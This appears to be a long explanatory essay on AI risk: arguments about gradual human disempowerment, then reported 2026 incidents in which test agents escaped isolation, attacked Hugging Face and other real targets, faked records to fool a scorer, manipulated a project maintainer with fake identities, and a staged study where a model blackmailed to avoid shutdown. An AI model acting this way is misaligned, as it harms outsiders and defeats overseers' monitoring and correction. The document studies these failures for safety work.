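Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, disputes that humanity as a whole would lose control. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that the income would still go to the people who own the companies and computers. Even if AI systems earned wages, they would be so easy to copy that competition could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. People with money would also still decide which films, news and ideas sell.

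On this view, power would become concentrated among a few people but would stay with humans. Davidson can't see how the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would lose control of systems that served them faithfully and warned them of the danger. He guesses that if researchers solve alignment, it is about ten times as likely that a few people end up with nearly all power as that every human loses it.

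Kulveit, writing for himself, answered this type of objection in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. When he says that people will lose their economic power, critics reply that the state will redistribute income. When he says that the state will need people less, they point to democratic culture. When he says that AI may change the culture, they return to economic or political remedies. Each reply is reasonable alone, but each assumes that people still have power in another area.

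A share in a company has value only if courts and police enforce the owner's rights. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on investments has nothing to fall back on if the state stops protecting those investments. People who came to live on investments would therefore depend more on the state at a time when it needed them less.

Kulveit also asks whom the AI would be aligned to. Large companies and governments would build the most important systems, which would serve those institutions rather than individual people. People can keep formal authority over an institution after losing real control of it. Britain's tax office, for example, collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how much it collects or what the government spends it on. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, makes a similar comparison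 to English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created.

The comparison with kings only partly supports Kulveit and Duvenaud's argument. It shows that someone can keep a title and lose control, but not that everyone could lose control at once and without a struggle. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France lost their power in violent revolutions and were beheaded, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to those who refused. The power that the kings lost also went to other people.

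Davidson tried to construct a more convincing version. In his scenario, many AI companies compete, and products that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers outsell honest ones. People who insist on honest AI use it less and fall behind, until their caution looks old-fashioned. Meanwhile, a growing share of resources goes to things that the AI systems pursue but no human values. He finds this possible but not convincing, because it requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years while millions of AI systems work on alignment. He expects those systems either to fix the misalignment or to be misaligned enough to cause a more familiar disaster.

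Despite their dispute, he and Kulveit both think that most people could lose their influence. It may make little practical difference to someone with no shares and no job whether a few owners hold the power or nobody does, but it makes a large difference to the remedy. Voters who act early enough can tax a small group of owners or break up its companies, but they can't do this to a process that no one directs.

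### What anyone could measure

To detect a gradual loss of human influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular content they produce, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. *Tracking AI Influence*, a personal website, collects indicators of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues don't say what levels would be critical, but list finding them among their research priorities. If AI wrote half of a country's news, its journalists could have lost their influence, or they could just be using good tools.

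How well institutions serve people today is also uncertain. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the theory relies on institutions serving people well enough for corrections to work. If they don't, the corrections may already be weak, and remedies that depend on them could fail. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition even for military AI alone, and warns that people might not detect the loss of influence until they had already given up their authority.

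Several papers in 2026 tried to supply more precision. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for one person who takes advice from an AI system:

Disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone at the start − what the person can now expect to achieve

Both terms measure value by the person's original goals. Suppose someone could have achieved outcomes worth 100 points without the adviser. If years of reliance have reduced this to 80, the index is 20. If a good adviser has instead raised the value to 130, the index is −30. Reliance on AI therefore doesn't always count as a loss. But the paper leaves for later the case in which the adviser changes what the person wants, which matters most for the claim about culture.

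*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. It distinguishes disempowerment from deference, since following good advice is often sensible. It also suggests that small effects could spread through competition. People will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams are more efficient, they could push everyone else out of the market even if their work departs from what people value.

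*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how skills fade, assuming that learning requires practice and some existing ability, and that people forget what they don't use. In the model, people keep their skills until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then abruptly become dependent on AI. Requiring them to do a fifth of their tasks without it preserves most of their ability. The paper also cites doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the bowel. Their detection rate was 21% lower when they had to work without it.

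*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, estimates how many years institutions have before the loss becomes irreversible. It assumes that they lose 8% of their capacity a year and tests rates from 3% to 15%. By itself, an 8% annual loss would halve an institution's capacity in about eight years, compared with about 23 years at 3% and four years at 15%, so the estimate depends largely on the rate chosen. The studies behind the 8% figure vary widely, and some measured losses of 10% or more in a month.

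These models help show which assumptions matter, but they mostly measure skill, and people can lose skill without losing influence. A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths can still vote, and a government can control a weapon that no minister could build. The evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI is much better than the evidence that they lose control of their institutions as a result.

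### Why there is no single date

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the loss of influence has no single date, because it reaches people at different times. A translator whose clients have switched to software has already lost some bargaining power, while a soldier may keep hers for decades. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing meaningful influence from losing every realistic means of regaining it. Disempowerment is permanent only when people have lost both, and dependence on AI need not lead to that.

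The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe matters more here than it does for a rogue agent, because gradual disempowerment happens as employers, ministries and customers choose to rely on AI. If those choices take decades, the loss of influence will too, which would give people more time to respond but wouldn't change the competitive incentives. As thezvi points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, though, "gradual" only means slow compared with a sudden takeover, and could still mean a few years.

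People might not agree that anything was going wrong while they were losing influence. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expected people to get richer for a while and informed observers to disagree in good faith about whether things were going well. The most important date would be the last one on which people could still reverse the process, and they might recognise it only after it had passed.

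## What current AI systems have done against instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that AI agents under test had attacked real people or companies without being told to. Until then, arguments about hostile AI had relied mostly on laboratory demonstrations and reasoning about future machines. In these cases, investigators could read much of what the agents wrote as they worked.

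### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. The test measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each task names one flaw in a program, and the agent must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, which is common in such tests. It gave each agent an isolated virtual computer and did not intend the agents to reach the internet or one another.

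Many of the tasks had no honest solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the named flaw can't lead to the flag. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

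The agents bypassed their isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a server that supplied them with software. They had been doing this on and off since May, and OpenAI's technical report describes several occasions when staff saw part of this activity.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left notes for one another on the server, then reached the internet through it | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders of incident response did not learn how much it mattered |
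| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | An alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents. The staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Staff found the intrusion and rebuilt the server, which erased the notes. They then restarted the tests |
| 8 to 10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found login details for Hugging Face accounts | Did not notice |
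| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 and 20 July | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers | An alert on 19 July started an investigation, which found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The new message board began when one agent with an impossible task asked the others for ideas. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the board over the next five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In less than 13 hours, these agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private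 collections of the company's code.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several company credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know for a week that its agents were responsible, and that a similar delay could be much more serious if the target were a bank or a hospital. OpenAI already had a system that monitors agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it in these tests.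 OpenAI later calculated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Why the agents attacked

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The attack had at first looked like an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had also read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

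OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

This was reward hacking, on a far larger scale than the earlier cases of programs finding shortcuts in games. It also required cooperation. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents ran experiments to help the rest, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on shared tasks, and it thinks the agents carried this habit over to work they were supposed to do alone.

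Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, but the agents were still doing this to pass a test. The incident is good evidence that AI agents will gather resources to reach a goal, but much weaker evidence that they would try to keep power once they had reached it.

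The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised they were going beyond what they were allowed to do. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then added "Yet goal solution." Another paused because its instructions did not cover real companies, but continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A few refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

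The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them small trials that were easy to spot and meant to fool the automatic scorer. Redwood researcher Greenblatt writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst examples, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description.

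These findings have large limitations. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They noticed that the model's accounts tended to adopt the agents' point of view, so they may have made the agents look better than they were. The agreement also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters a great deal for judging future danger.

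People who are not alarmed by the incident can point out that OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible tasks and enormous budgets, switched off safeguards and did not watch the agents closely. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, and found that these could reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The agents had no aim beyond a better score, and they did little lasting harm.

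People who find the incident alarming reply that the agents knew the rules. METR reports that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the named flaw, although OpenAI has not published the exact wording. The agents discussed this limit at length and then worked hard to get around it. OpenAI had also intended to keep the agents isolated, and its staff missed or misjudged several warnings over two months. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

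Both accounts are accurate, but they concern different questions. The unusual conditions explain why the attack happened in this test and not in millions of ordinary conversations. They are less reassuring about AI companies' own use of their newest models, which often run with fewer safeguards than customers get.

### Attacks during other tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems in three incidents, and it later found a fourth. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside firm. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the firm's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake.

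In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library where most users of the programming language Python get their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An OpenAI model broke into a real website because of the same kind of mistake, as OpenAI (2026) announced in August.

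Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless about possible harm and interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, which the company calls biased reasoning.

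In a more hopeful case, an internal Anthropic research model broke into other people's accounts while treating the real internet as a copy, but stopped as soon as it recognised its mistake. When researchers reran the model from earlier points in the same task, however, it usually carried on with the attack. Because a single good outcome can be luck, measured rates are better evidence than anecdotes.

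AISI's incident differed because AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents' task was to break into a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions against real people, organisations or services, across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

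In the worst run, Mythos 5 deliberately tried to deceive a maintainer of a real open-source project. It had mistakenly connected the project with the exercise and submitted malicious code to it. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the agents had been taking unsanctioned actions for up to three days.

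AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to conclude that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

### Whether Mythos 5 was merely confused

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes Mythos 5 ruling out one method early on because it would cause real-world harm. The model later used that method, went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation, and continued after writing that "the consequences are genuine". Its written reasoning fits both a model that attacks a real person because it mistakenly thinks the person is simulated, which better information should correct, and a model that would attack anyway, which is a more serious fault.

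AISI tested the two explanations in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published on 23 October. Its researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work up to the attack, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They also rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rewritten summary did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model agreed that an attack was harmful when researchers asked, but still attacked when they let it continue instead.

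Mythos 5 sometimes argued wrongly that a real target was simulated, but never that a simulated target was real. If the model were simply confused, it should make some mistakes of both kinds. AISI calls the pattern motivated reasoning. It found the same kind of unsanctioned behaviour in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In Anthropic's experiments on the Python incident, stronger hints that the environment was real also made little difference, but Mythos 5 did stop when the researchers gave it unambiguous proof. The model's view of its situation therefore seems to have had some influence, though it took far more evidence to stop the model than it should have. Neither organisation can say exactly what caused the behaviour, because a model's written reasoning may omit or misrepresent what led to its actions.

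Biased reasoning also makes such conduct harder to catch. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which checks models' reasoning for signs of recklessness, would have missed the Python attack because it accepted the model's arguments that everything was simulated. But Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July.

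### A false tip to the police

Anthropic reported a wider set of problems on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

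In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case. The police said it was unacceptable that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the incident.

The false tip is trivial compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but it weakens the argument that only the most powerful models cause trouble. It also shows how easily an agent can burden strangers. If the tip had looked more believable, detectives might have spent days on it, and nobody at Anthropic would have known why.

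### What staged tests can add

Researchers had been deliberately eliciting bad behaviour from AI models for years before these incidents. In the best-known experiment, which Anthropic published in June 2025, a model had access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that a man at the company planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In its write-up, *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

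The researchers had worked to get this result. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that they closed off each harmless way out that a model found. When a model emailed the chief executive, for example, they added that the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch said he wanted the demonstration to be as shocking as possible, to teach people what the risks looked like.

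Critics thought this proved very little. AISI researchers complained in July 2025 that many such studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and invited exaggerated conclusions. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said it was easy to steer a model towards a result that would make headlines. The 96% figure measures what a model does after researchers have removed nearly every alternative, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model would blackmail its user in an office.

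The incidents of 2026 answer part of this criticism, because nobody was trying to make the agents misbehave. But some of the incidents accidentally repeated the design of the blackmail study. The agents at OpenAI and AISI had impossible tasks, which also left them no legitimate option, and they turned to illegitimate ones. Being given an impossible or badly specified task is more realistic than discovering a secret affair in an inbox, because employers often give people such tasks.

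In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used staged tests to check whether four models would sabotage AI safety research, and confirmed no cases. They warned that the models' ability to recognise a test limited what anyone could conclude from this.

### Whether newer models behave better

Several tests since the summer suggest that newer models break rules less often. The table gives the main measured rates, which can be compared only within a row because each row covers a different test.

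| Test | Behaviour | Worst rate | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail study, June 2025 | Threatens to reveal an affair | Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 96% | GPT-4.1, 80% |
| Anthropic's simulated copy of the Python incident, September 2026 | Takes a severely harmful action | Mythos 5, about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30% |
| Anthropic's replay of the AISI attack, October 2026 | Starts the attack on the open-source project | Mythos 5, 83% | Three other models, 0% to 13% |
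| Deliberately weakened sandbox, November 2026 | Uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5, 39% | Mythos 5.2, 3.1%; Opus 5.5, 3.3% |

How often a model misbehaves in a test can depend heavily on where researchers start it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when researchers restarted the models at a chosen point in the record of the attack, Mythos 5 went ahead with it 83% of the time. In AISI's original exercise, Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 21% of its runs.

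The sandbox figures come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A fall from 39% to 3.1% within a few months is a large improvement, if it reflects how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, that an early version of Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

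A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the result. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 runs and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in three of the four runs in which it suspects nothing. The testers would record a misbehaviour rate of 3%, while the rate in real work that aroused no suspicion could be 75%. Nobody has found that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but a low test score alone can't rule it out.

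In one version of the blackmail study, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in fewer than 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In the copy of the Python incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. A model has reason to behave well if it thinks researchers are judging its character, but if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise, it may consider every target acceptable to attack. Claude attacked real companies while wrongly believing it was in such an exercise.

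Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in the AISI scenario because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two explanations could both be true. The training explanation has some independent support, since Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not included. Anthropic also concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning that Mythos 5 was this misaligned, so good results from similar checks on its successors warrant caution.

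### Hostility and present danger

None of the investigators found signs of ill will. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise Claude had been given, and no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. OpenAI's agents did coordinate and falsify records, but they were trying to pass a test. Mythos 5 treated the maintainer it tried to manipulate only as an obstacle or a means. This indifference was enough to lead to fraud, data theft and the destruction of records.

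The agents had narrow aims, which is somewhat reassuring, but this limited the harm less than one might expect. OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after obtaining the correct flags, because they had a false belief about the scorer. People who set a narrow task therefore can't assume that an agent will limit the means it uses to complete it.

People using ordinary AI assistants currently appear to face little danger from attacks like these. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and public models run behind filters that the testers had removed. The danger is greater for outsiders whose systems might help an agent complete its task. They have no contract with the AI company and may not know that a test is happening. In several of AISI's cases, only an alert person stopped the attack.

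The companies have tightened their security and monitoring since these incidents, as one would expect from Ng's comparison with aviation. But engineers can learn from a failure only if they notice it. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week late, and Anthropic had to search 481 million records to be reasonably sure it had found every serious case.

The safeguards also cover only the models the companies control. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. A person who runs a downloaded model at home can choose whether to monitor it.

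## What would make the risk grow

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did limited damage. Agents with greater capabilities, a more ambitious aim or wider access could have done much more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, analyzes such dangers in terms of three factors: the harmful actions an AI agent could take (means), whether it might attempt them (motive), and whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards (opportunity). Serious harm requires all three, so reducing any one of them reduces the danger.

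METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning, and information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

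METR expected this to change within months. When it published its findings on 19 May, OpenAI's agents had already spent a week leaving notes for one another on a company server.

The companies could withdraw from the study without explanation and remove confidential details. METR admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. These concessions are more likely to have made the study understate problems than overstate them. The models METR examined are also several releases old.

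### Means: longer tasks

A common measure of an agent's ability is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can finish. According to Anthropic figures reported in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, could reliably complete tasks that take people four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take them 12 hours. As of March 2025, this length had been doubling every seven months, and by June 2026 Anthropic said it was doubling about every four.

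The risk of losing control of AI would grow if agents became more reliable over long tasks, because an agent that wanted to stay hidden for weeks would have to get a great many steps right. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% a step, the chance is 90%, so a small gain in reliability can make a plan likely to succeed when it would usually have failed.

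METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but the newest models have become hard to measure this way. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

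AI agents' abilities are also uneven. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, and made nothing in four attempts.

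*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. As of November, none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. AI agents' poor judgement protects people for now, since an agent needs good judgement to run a long, hidden campaign. But customers also want good judgement from AI workers, so AI companies are trying hard to supply it.

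### Means: AI that does AI research

AI could gain these missing abilities much faster if it did the research itself. Amodei describes this process, recursive self-improvement, as a spectrum (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At one end, companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code that filters training data. At the other, which he calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor without human help or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei says AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon.

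Full self-improvement would give AI systems more means to act against human interests and leave people less time to examine each new system. A model with a hidden fault could also pass it on to its successor.

Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about how close this is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, which has an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes.

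| | TasteVal | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Chose experiments on a fixed problem, which a separate AI coder carried out | Thought of a new method, programmed it and tested it |
| Human comparison | The best attempt by an expert on each of eight tasks | One published method |
| Computing budget | 40 hours on one chip for each attempt | 3,000 chip-hours for each model |
| Best result | Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain |
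| Pace of change | Efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 | Not measured |

In TasteVal, a model is twice as efficient as an expert if it reaches the same score with half the computing time, such as 20 hours on a chip instead of 40. The figure of 2.3 is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differed enormously between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. Before December 2025, efficiency had doubled only every 14 months. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

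The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Measured by final score alone, the models' performance doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Speed can grow faster than quality because a model that finds the easy improvements in half the time must still find harder ones to get a better final score.

InnovationEval was harder because the model had to supply the idea. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Owen and Bye then tested newer models that had probably seen the published paper during training, but even these did not match the human method. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding that method without saying so. This suggests that models also have trouble carrying out a good idea once they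 have it.

The two studies are compatible. TasteVal gave models a clear score to improve, a competent programmer and a problem someone else had chosen, and AI does best under these conditions. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

In TasteVal, too, none of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified included a major component that was new to the literature. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and some changed a known method. The human experts invented nothing either, so the result may reflect the tasks as much as the models' abilities. InnovationEval is better evidence on invention, but it covers only one human discovery, and the two models that attempted it without prior knowledge are older than Opus 5.5.

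TasteVal and InnovationEval both found AI models handling random variation in scores poorly. Training a model twice by the same method gives slightly different scores by chance. The strongest human experts in TasteVal measured this variation first and then ignored any improvement smaller than it, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. In InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical runs until they got a better score by luck, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. A laboratory that relied on such AI researchers would have to check everything they reported, which would take up much of the time they saved.

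Neither study measured how well AI chooses what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with experienced researchers' choices. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement, and other human researchers would agree about 77% of the time.

The tasks that AI does badly limit how much it can speed up a whole project, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 60 on programming and 40 on choosing problems and interpreting results. If AI did all the programming instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so research would go only 2.5 times as fast. TasteVal suggests that AI is now shortening part of those 40 days too. Choosing better experiments also helps with the shortage of chips,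 which might otherwise hold research back, because a researcher who chooses twice as well gets the same results from half the computing time.

METR concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol did not make fully automated AI research possible. Later evidence supports the same conclusion for newer models, but it also shows that AI has started to improve quickly at a part of research where people recently had a large lead.

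### Motive: rewards for seeming to succeed

Agents learn to break rules mainly because training rewards undetected cheating. 80,000 Hours points out that such cheating becomes easier as developers set harder tasks, because the answers are harder to check.

An agent can have a reason to take resources without any ambition to rule the world. Agents usually have a limited computing budget, and an agent about to run out can finish its task and earn its reward by finding more computing power elsewhere. When Claude Opus 4.6 found that the account it was supposed to use had no credit left, it searched online for a free AI model and used that, reasoning that the scorer would look only at the output. 80,000 Hours considers the wish for more computing power the main reason an agent might have started a rogue deployment in mid-2026.

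METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete hard tasks or appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. The summer's incidents fit this pattern, since the agents were trying to pass a test.

Longer tasks could increase the risk. An agent with five minutes of work gains little from stolen passwords, but one that must run a project for six months could use them repeatedly. The argument for instrumental convergence therefore gets stronger as tasks get longer, even if the agent's final goal remains ordinary.

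If developers punish a model when they catch it cheating, it may learn to hide its cheating better. A safer approach is to check the work itself more thoroughly, so that cheating fails, and to reward agents for admitting that they couldn't do a task. Employers can also help by not giving agents impossible tasks.

It is unclear whether AI models are becoming more or less inclined to act against human interests. Newer Claude models broke rules less often in tests, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of trials, up from 7% for the model before it.

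### Opportunity: wider access and less checking

An agent can do only what its permissions allow, and people are giving agents broader permissions. According to 80,000 Hours, most people who use agents at technology companies let them act without asking for approval. The agent then has the same access as the employee, including the ability to start jobs on the company's cloud computers. People do this because an agent that keeps asking permission saves them much less time.

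Companies still protect their most important assets. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve any access to a model's weights as of May, so an agent trying to steal them would have needed to persuade or deceive someone else. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. Such safeguards work whatever an agent's goals are, but they also slow people down, so companies can apply them to only a small part of their work.

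People also check a shrinking share of what agents do. thezvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes figures OpenAI published when it released GPT-5.6. In six months, the amount of text agents processed inside the company had grown about 22-fold, and the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold. OpenAI cautioned that these figures measure use, not research progress. No company could hire enough people to read 22 times as much text, so other AI systems have to do most of the checking.

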